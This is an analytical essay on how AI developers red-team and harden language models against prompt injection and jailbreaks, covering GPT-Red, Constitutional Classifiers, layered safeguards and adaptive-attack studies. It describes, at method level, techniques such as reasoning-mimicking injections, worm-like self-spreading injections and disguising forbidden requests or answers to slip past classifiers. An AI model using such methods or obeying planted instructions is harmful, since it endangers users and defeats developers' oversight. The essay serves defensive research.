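OpenAI argues that its access to its own models, its computing power and its knowledge of its own defences will keep it ahead of outside attackers, but each of these advantages helps less than it might seem.

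Outsiders cannot read an agent's hidden reasoning, but anyone with an account can test attacks on the product. Shi and colleagues use response probabilities in two of their procedures, and note that outsiders can often approximate these too. The developer also has the advantage of testing in private, while a criminal who tests an attack on the real product may reveal it to the developer, who can block it and ban the account.

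Few criminals could afford a training run the size of GPT-Red's, but they may not need one. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 building a highly successful attack against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The version they attacked had no defences against injection and lacked the public product's additional protections, so attacking a hardened product should cost more. Still, a criminal needs only one of the many weaknesses that the developer has to find and fix. The results for GPT-5.5 also suggest that a criminal would not need a specially trained attack model if he had a capable model that would write injections and could test them on the target.

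Criminals can also use better models, and a better model is not always harder to attack. Shi and colleagues found that models that followed instructions better were sometimes more vulnerable, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. A developer may therefore have to keep hardening its products just to keep up with attackers.

A developer that knows its own defences can aim its tests at weak points. OpenAI did not make full use of this knowledge in its main tests of GPT-Red, which targeted the model without the safeguards that surround it in a product. OpenAI notes that leaving out the safeguards makes the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. The tests are also narrower than real attacks, because OpenAI chooses the setting, the goal and the place where GPT-Red may insert text. A criminal, who chooses all three, might plant text in several places or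 pursue a kind of theft that nobody at OpenAI has thought to simulate. Shi and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to list every attack.

There are also many attackers. A thousand criminals who each try a hundred injections make 100,000 attempts. A large developer can probably run more tests than that, but its tests may resemble each other, whereas a thousand people will bring different ideas and targets. The number of attempts matters more once the product is in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, a thousand attempts would produce about 38 successes on average if no other safeguards stopped them.

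Attackers can also wait to strike until a new feature appears that the developer has had little time to test, or until an attack is most valuable, though the next update may make the attack useless. A developer that finds an attack first still protects nobody until users receive a fix. GPT-Red could break GPT-5.5, which was already in use. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist such attacks, but until people switched to it, they depended on other safeguards and on criminals not finding the same weaknesses.

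Outsiders sometimes find the same attacks as GPT-Red. An early version of GPT-Red discovered that it could mislead a model with text resembling the model's own reasoning, which worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI acknowledges that the academic researchers Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently discovered this attack around the same time. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-Red had also found injections that spread like a computer worm, with simulated agents copying them into their own emails and files. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari had already described injections that pass from one model to another.

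The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough idea of how many attacks remain undiscovered. Suppose a developer has found 100 kinds of attack, and outsiders then report 20, 10 of which the developer already knew. The developer has apparently found about half of all attacks, which puts the total near 200. If it had known only one of the 20, the total would be nearer 2,000. Both searches probably find the easiest attacks first, so the true total is likely higher than these estimates.

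On this view, the attack that Ye and colleagues also found is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that outsiders and OpenAI are looking for attacks in some of the same places. The Atlas attacker also found strategies that appeared in no outside report. That result is more ambiguous, since it could also mean that there are so many possible attacks that criminals will find others that OpenAI has missed. It would help to know what share of the attacks reported by outsiders OpenAI's attackers had already found, but OpenAI doesn't give that figure in its announcements or its paper.

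## Safeguards around the model and the response to attacks after release

When someone reports a new attack on a product already in use, the developer usually has to respond before it can train a new model. Changing the safeguards around the model is faster. Engineers first reproduce the attack and judge how serious it is. They then block it with a quick rule or code change, train a classifier to catch similar attacks, include the attack in a later model's training, and test the product again.

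### The life of a reported attack

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of Amazon's report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

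Anthropic then tried the same task on other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after the suspension. The classifier may have been ready sooner, since the restoration date also depended on the government.

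Some fixes take much less time. In July 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The security firm Zenity Labs reported a flaw in ChatGPT Workspace Agents on June 4, 2026. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and had fixed the flaw by June 8, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*. Both attacks relied partly on ordinary software flaws. Engineers can fix such flaws by correcting the code, but they can't remove a model's tendency to obey planted text that way.

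Retraining the model is slower than updating the safeguards around it. OpenAI sent a retrained Atlas agent to all users in December 2025, but didn't say in its announcement when it had first found the attacks that prompted the update. Other improvements come only with the next model, such as those from training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red.

Retesting often restarts the process. From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two organizations met about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led it to change the product or retrain its classifiers, and others exposed errors in how it enforced its policies.

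### Reporting and triage

Developers need a way to rank reports because they can't treat every one as an emergency. Anthropic is developing a scale for jailbreaks related to cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has published a draft. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities beyond those of their existing tools, works on many kinds of task, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to obtain.

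A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do scores zero overall, however easy it is to use. One of Anthropic's examples is the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall even if the product has not become more secure.

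Developers still grade reports on their own products. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), by two researchers who test AI safeguards, argues that this gives developers a reason to understate problems. It adds that developers set their own deadlines for fixes, and that the reward programmes for reports on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons forbid researchers to publish their findings, even after a fix. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks is more open.

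Many people who find jailbreaks have nowhere to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A fast repair process helps little if reports never reach the engineers. The US policy institute CNAS (2026) recommends that the government set up a central process to receive such reports and assess their severity.

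### Google Workspace's continuous process

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google handles attacks on the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google pays outside researchers for reports of indirect prompt injection. It also learns of new attacks from human red teams, automated red teaming, and public sources such as social media and blogs.

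Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they have seen it before, label its technique and likely impact, and assign it to the team responsible. The attack then goes into a central catalogue. A tool called Simula generates many synthetic variants of the catalogued attacks. Google divides these variants into one set for training its defences and another for testing them.

Fixed rules are the quickest defences to update. They can require the user to confirm an action, clean up suspicious web links, or restrict which tools the assistant may use in sequence. Engineers can change them through a central settings system without retraining anything, and can block a particular pattern of text as an emergency "point fix". Other defences take more work to update. Google retrains its classifiers on the synthetic variants, rewrites the instructions given to the language models that check for attacks,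 and trains Gemini to ignore planted commands.

Finally, Google simulates attacks on whole products, once with a new defence switched on and once with it off. The comparison measures what the defence adds to those already in place. A filter that catches 90% of attacks on its own adds little if older defences already stop the same 90%. Gavish reports that hardening Gemini has reduced the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures. The test attacks are variants of ones Google has catalogued, so even a good result would not show how well the defences handle a kind of attack that nobody has reported.

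### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its reporting programme because fixing them needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. That approach goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which noted that attackers had beaten even strong new defences within hours of release. It proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly instead of relying on one defence to withstand every attack.

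In their method, a language model takes each jailbreak the developer has seen and writes up to 1,000 imitations that make other forbidden requests. The developer then uses the imitations and harmless requests to retrain a classifier that screens what users type. The researchers tested this against six kinds of jailbreak on three models. After the classifier was retrained using one real example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average. The success rate of altered versions, which the classifier had not been trained on, fell by 93.6%.

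When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of the test attacks still succeeded. With 1,000 imitations of each kind, about 1.3% succeeded.

The researchers also tested automatically written rules that block particular patterns of text, much like Google's emergency fixes. These rules cut the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold but were noticeably less effective against altered versions. A text rule can therefore provide temporary protection while developers train a classifier, but an attacker may get past it by modestly changing the attack.

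The attacks in the experiment were easier to defend against than real ones would be. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained classifier to find a way past it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. They point out that responding quickly helps most when each failure does little harm. A developer can interrupt a scheme that takes $50 from each of thousands of people, but a single theft of $10 million may be over before anyone reports it.

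### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its own classifiers so that it could adapt them to new threats. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get from the model. For chemistry, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. Language models used the list to generate many example conversations, some of them written as jailbreak attempts. The researchers trained two classifiers on these conversations. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and cuts it off if it becomes harmful. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

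The researchers invited 405 people to break an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let the model continue briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer.

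The early version also refused many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical one. It blocked over 95% of held-out jailbreaks in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the early version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

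Further testing showed that attackers could get past this design by scattering a forbidden request through harmless-looking text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the question. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so they looked for ways to use it only on suspicious conversations.

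In the researchers' final system, a linear probe checks every exchange. The probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange. The table compares this system with three others the researchers tested, including their own version of the older design.

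| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found / attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

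The final system uses about a fortieth as much computing power as the single exchange classifier and less than a twentieth as much as the older design. The refusal rate improved more modestly, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design to 0.05% in the final system, although they compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. These rates include correct refusals, so the share of legitimate requests refused must be lower.

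The evidence on security is weaker than the ranking makes it look, because the counts are so small. If the final system were no stronger than the older design, testers would expect to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but would still have roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems combined had 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. This combined result is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps, although the rewards and questions varied between tests.

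Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants in the reward programme had not found one for the two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Even a successful jailbreak may give an attacker poor answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguise techniques to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

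### GPT-5.6's layers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar mix of defences for the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. These defences mainly target biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse. OpenAI trains the models to refuse dangerous requests. For Sol and Terra, it also uses activation classifiers, which, like Anthropic's probe, examine the model's internal activity. If the activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it.

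On all three models, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules then reads those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. Other automated systems look across several conversations for dangerous patterns that no single message would reveal.

OpenAI may review, restrict or ban an account that triggers enough warnings. Towards the end of the 2025 tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak, but it had to trigger many warnings to do so. It could do this only because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account first, but might have opened another.

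Researchers with a legitimate need can apply for trusted access. OpenAI checks who they are and then permits more sensitive work, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. The same request can therefore get different answers depending on who sends it.

Before release, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years of work by one Nvidia A100 chip. It promises to continue automated red teaming while people use GPT-5.6, and to reproduce, fix and retest the jailbreaks that others report.

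The best jailbreak from this search hardly reduced the model's performance. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. The disguises that Anthropic's researchers tried on Opus 4 had reduced that model's performance far more. With blocking on, the jailbroken Sol solved 10% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. As with the resignation email, this shows improvement only against an attack that OpenAI had used to guide the repair.

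UK AISI's results were less encouraging. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about by launch, but UK AISI expects to find similar ones. Unlike criminals, the testers could read the safety model's reasoning and see immediately which messages the classifiers had flagged.

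*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports on a test by FAR.AI, the non-profit Gleave leads. None of the test's attacks produced a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 at an estimated cost below $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Safeguards can evidently raise attack costs a great deal, but such a large price gap also makes attackers more likely to switch to less protected models.

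We can learn little about ordinary fraud from any of this. Anthropic places fraud and scams outside the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, although separate classifiers cover some of these topics.

### Why layers do not multiply neatly

Developers use several layers because each one misses some attacks. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. Suppose there are three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

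0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three miss the same attacks, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Real systems probably fall somewhere between, because some attacks are harder for every layer to detect. If each layer misses 55% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 5% of the rest, it still misses 10% overall. But about 1.7% of all attacks get past all three layers, 17 times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of these come from the hardest tenth, and a skilled attacker will look for attacks of that kind.

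OpenAI's published figures suggest a similar overlap. On a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity cases, the detection rate was 74.9% for prompts, 79.8% for the model's answers and 80.6% overall. OpenAI does not say whether the prompt and answer figures cover the same cases. If they do, and the two checks failed independently, the combined system would have missed about 5% of cases, but it missed 19.4%. For biology, the same calculation gives about 1.3%, and the system missed 5.2%. In both fields, it missed roughly four times as many cases as independence would predict.

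Developers can reduce the overlap by making the layers different from each other. For this reason, OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and their external classifier agreed less closely than scores from two external classifiers. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two external classifiers, even though the probe used almost no compute. A second layer that uses different evidence can therefore add more protection than one that is similar to the first and needs more compute.

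False alarms can add up across layers. If any one of three layers can block a request, and each wrongly blocks a different 0.1% of legitimate requests, users lose 0.3% of them. A developer can avoid this by blocking only when two layers agree, but then an attacker needs to fool only one of them. Anthropic's final system is a compromise. The probe sends far more traffic to the second classifier than the system eventually blocks, but the second classifier never checks attacks that the probe misses.

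### The cost to legitimate users

Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, which OpenAI acknowledges can create "friction for benign users". Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model. OpenAI also calls action against whole accounts a "coarse tool", since defenders and attackers often do the same kind of work.

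Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably safe but resemble dangerous ones, and calls this zone a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then reaches harmless material before anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added after Amazon's report flagged still more harmless coding and debugging requests.

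Each response to a new attack can add false alarms in this way. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) to expect false alarms from a different set of Fable 5's safeguards, which restrict its use in developing other AI models, as the company refined them against new threats. Even a low refusal rate can affect many people. A service that refused 0.05% of 100 million daily requests would refuse 50,000 a day, most of them probably harmless if attacks are rare.

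False alarms need not increase, however. When Peng and colleagues retrained their classifier, they adjusted its threshold to keep refusals of ordinary requests close to the original level, and it still stopped most new attacks. Developers can also loosen one layer while relying on another. In OpenAI's tests of the models without their outer safeguards, Sol handled 98.9% of harmless biology requests without refusing, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, leaving slightly more for the classifiers to catch.

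## Whether fixing known attacks protects against new ones

When Peng and colleagues retrained their classifier on a few jailbreaks, it stopped almost all further jailbreaks of the same kinds. But attackers can look for other kinds, so the value of a fix depends on how many of those still work.

One view is that a product has a limited number of weaknesses, so after each fix the next weakness takes longer to find, until searching is no longer worthwhile. The opposite view is that the supply of weaknesses is open-ended, so attackers respond to each fix by exploiting a different weakness, and the product remains as easy to break as before.

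Suppose a product has 100 weaknesses and each round of testing finds and fixes a fifth of those that remain. The first round finds 20 and the tenth finds fewer than three, leaving about 11. If the number of weaknesses is instead unlimited, the tenth round also finds 20, and criminals who search equally hard can find weaknesses as easily as before.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Security researchers have long debated the same question about ordinary software. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) examined how often people reported new flaws in several operating systems as the systems aged. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods, which would suggest that many flaws remain. In that case, he argued, a criminal is unlikely to find the same flaw a researcher has just found. Fixing it would then prevent little harm, while announcing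 it would help criminals attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) did find depletion in *Milk or Wine*, a study of 15 versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. New code brings new flaws, which can hide a decline in the old ones, so they counted the flaws already present in the first version separately. These made up 62% of all reported flaws, and the rate of new reports about them fell over the period. The fall was slow, however, and the median lifetime of such a flaw was at least 2.6 years.

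Rescorla's argument also depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the yearly rate at 15% to 20% for reported flaws in browsers, phones and other common software. The difference in samples may explain much of the gap, since someone who keeps a flaw secret has reason to choose one that others will miss. At these rates, fixing 100 flaws would remove about 6 to 20 that others would have found in the following year.

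### What carries over to language models

Part of Rescorla's worry does not apply to AI products that run on the developer's own servers. The developer can update every user at once and need not publish the attacks it finds, so a fix gives criminals little help, though it may still prevent little harm.

The OpenBSD result is harder to apply to language models. Correcting a line of code removes one flaw and usually leaves the rest of the program unchanged. A language model has no equivalent line to correct, and training it against an attack changes its behaviour more widely, which may block attacks nobody has tried yet or weaken the model elsewhere. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, in which training early versions to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text the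 user had pasted in.

Most of OpenBSD's code also stayed the same for more than seven years, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. A new model may have weaknesses that the old one lacked, but the developer can train it on the attacks already collected.

It is also unclear when two attacks count as the same one. Two people who find the same faulty line of code have plainly found the same flaw, but two injections may share hardly a word and still mislead a model in the same way. The supply of attacks is practically endless if every wording counts separately. If only techniques count, it may be fairly small, and training could exhaust it by teaching a model to resist each technique however an attacker words it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether models learn to resist techniques or only wordings.

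### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences seem to block little more than the particular wordings of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their adaptive attacks came from automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

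One of the 12, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injections. Pre-written attacks from a public test succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96%. Against two defences that mark or repeat the user's instructions, pre-written attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Attacks beat three of the four separate filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

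Keeping the workings of a defence called MELON secret from attackers helped, but not much. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when it knew exactly how MELON worked.

Nasr and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where training a model on a fixed set of attacks also failed once attackers adapted. Only training that recalculated the attacks against the model as it learned produced lasting resistance, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's self-play is closer to this method than to training on a fixed set. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a one-off fix than against a hardening cycle, in which the developer can respond to the new attack.

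The experiment also provides little evidence about how much computing power attacks need. The researchers gave their attackers plenty because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A defence that made attacks take ten times as much computing power would still have counted as a failure.

Google DeepMind had found a similar but less dramatic pattern. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary attacks on defended versions of Gemini with attacks adapted to the defence, and the adapted attacks did better in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, the defence may have held up, or the search for a better attack may have been too weak. A perfect adaptive attacker would never do worse than an ordinary one, because it could always use the original attack.

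A later Gemini result shows how a search can miss a weakness. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique. The unrestricted attacker did worse, presumably because it spent too few attempts on the technique that worked best.

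### More successful attacks, weaker defence

A developer that trains a model on an attacker's successes may miss any techniques the attacker overlooked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attacker that breaks a model most often provides the best training material.

The researchers ran two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. Each attacker tried to inject instructions into 560 training tasks, and the researchers trained the models on every injection that worked. One training method had the model imitate what it had done when no attack was present. The other used reinforcement learning to reward the model for finishing the user's task without following the injected instructions.

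The researchers then tested the trained models on 40 cases from AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel tasks. They used three attacks absent from the training, two of which could adapt over roughly 250 attempts per case. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best across the 40 cases. The last column covers PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
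|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. PISmith also supplied more attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282. But with reinforcement learning, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was much easier to break than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, with attack success rates of 47.5% and 27.5%. Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

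Only one of these gaps is large, at 47.5% against 27.5%, or 19 of 40 cases against 11. If the two training sets were equally good, chance would still produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten. The other three gaps are one or two cases each, and one of them favours PISmith. We also had less reason to expect a difference on Llama-8B, because the two attackers had broken similar shares of the training tasks, 27.32% and 25.18%. The results are good evidence that more successful attacks need not make a better defence, but only weak evidence that they make a worse one.

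### Thousands of rewordings

He and colleagues think this happened because both attackers reused a few strategies, as OpenAI's attacker often did in early experiments with a single defender. PISmith and RL-Hammer include incentives for variety, but these apply to the text of an attack, not its strategy. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that it could satisfy such incentives by changing the wording or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of attacks might therefore learn to resist only a handful of strategies.

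To test this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, the columns of a matrix X, and looked for a small dictionary D of basic strategies that could reproduce them in combination. They chose D and the weights Γ to minimise

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

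The first term is small when combinations of the basic strategies closely match the descriptions. The second penalises large weights, which pushes each combination towards only a few strategies. Two rewordings of one attack should then use the same dictionary entries.

A language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well each dictionary explained attacks of an unseen kind. If an attacker keeps discovering relevant strategies, this score should rise as its successful attacks accumulate. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, while PISmith's stagnated or drifted down early. The pattern fits the explanation, although nobody has checked the grader against human judgement.

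PIPETTE changes what the attacker earns. On top of the reward for success, it pays a bonus of

s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is the share of the attack that the current dictionary explains. A successful attack that is 90% explained earns a bonus of 0.1, and one that is 10% explained earns 0.9. The system regularly rebuilds the dictionary to include new strategies, so the attacker cannot keep earning a large bonus by repeating one.

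PIPETTE's attacker scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models. It also broke more training tasks than either rival, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-8B, so seeking variety did not make it less successful. Its attacks produced the strongest defence in all four setups. But it also supplied the most attacks, and the attackers sampled them differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

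The complete system adds a new training method for the defending model. It rewards the model for checking that each action serves the user's request, and gives feedback on individual words instead of a single mark for the whole task. The researchers also tried this on larger models, where the success rate of the stronger of the two adaptive attacks fell from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With SecOPD, a competing defence, the rate on Qwen3.6-27B was 30%.

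These models became safer without refusing ordinary tasks. When not under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.78% of its tasks, compared with 93.81% before the training. Simpler training can reduce task completion much more. When Llama-8B learned by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.21% to 15.46%.

The low success rates come from only 40 cases. A result of 5% means two successes, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. A small language model wrote the adaptive attacks without instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a better-equipped attacker could succeed more often.

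PIPETTE also goes through the cycle only once. He and colleagues note that a single pass cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only after hardening. They suspect a second pass might be difficult, because an attacker that hardly ever succeeds has too little to learn from. It would then be hard to tell whether no weaknesses remained or the attacker had failed to find them.

### How attackers narrow, and what this does to the defence

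Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed an attacker and a defender through three runs of twelve rounds each. The attacker wrote jailbreaks and earned a reward only when they succeeded. In each round, the attacker received two updates and the defender received one.

By the end, the attacks written for the same forbidden request were 37% to 39% less varied than at the start, as measured by the distance between numerical representations of their texts. The share of requests on which the first attempt beat the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell. Part of the drop may be due to attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tend to look more alike on this measure. Among attacks of similar length, the drop is roughly 30%.

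The defender did not keep up with the attacker, whose typical success rate against the current, partly hardened defender rose from about 4% in the first three attacker updates to about 40% in the last three. This seems to fit the open-ended view, but the defender learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round, so heavier training might have changed the outcome. Tava did not test whether the narrowing left the defender more exposed to other attacks. The stopping point was also chosen after interim results were in, which makes the findings look somewhat more certain than they are.

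Damianakis and Psounis cite what seems to be direct evidence of that harm from an earlier paper by the PIPETTE team, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained Qwen3-4B on standard attacks together with RL-Hammer attacks, most of which followed two templates. In Damianakis and Psounis's account, adding the RL-Hammer attacks raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

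But 25.7% appears to be the success rate before any of this training, because PIPETTE gives the same figure for the undefended model. The comparison therefore does not show the effect of clustering, which would require a second model trained on the same number of more varied attacks. Overall, the training lowered the average success rate of unseen pre-written attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of an adaptive attack from 57.5% to 40.0%. The rise in the one family, about 21 of 420 cases, suggests that training can improve a model against most attacks and still make it slightly worse against some.

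The same paper compares attackers with and without a reward for variety over five stages of training. He and colleagues trained a new defender on the attacks from each stage and tested it on attacks of a held-out kind. Across the stages, the success rate of the held-out attacks rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend favours variety, but defenders trained on the varied attacks were much more vulnerable at the first stage and only slightly less vulnerable at the last.

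### How many techniques there are

AutoPI, the attacker that Damianakis and Psounis built, needs no training and varies its attacks by working through a published catalogue of 34 injection techniques. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, its successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques, while the best of three rival attackers covered 22.

The most successful attacker, CtH, was also one of the narrower ones. With equal computing power, CtH, which was trained by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1% of scenarios, compared with 42.9% for the version of AutoPI that seeks variety. But more than 99% of CtH's successes used the same technique. A developer that used CtH alone would learn correctly that its model was weak, but would get a poor set of attacks to train it on.

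Together, the attackers made all 34 techniques work. AutoPI found 31 and its three rivals found 28 between them, with 25 in common. If the searches were independent, the overlap implies that about 35 techniques work in total (31 × 28 / 25). This suggests that working techniques are few enough for a handful of attackers to find nearly all of them, but the count could not include new ones, because the researchers labelled every success with a technique from the catalogue. Real attackers can also combine techniques, which AutoPI did not do. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks, so it is unknown whether covering more of the catalogue leads to a better defence.

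### The case that varied training generalises

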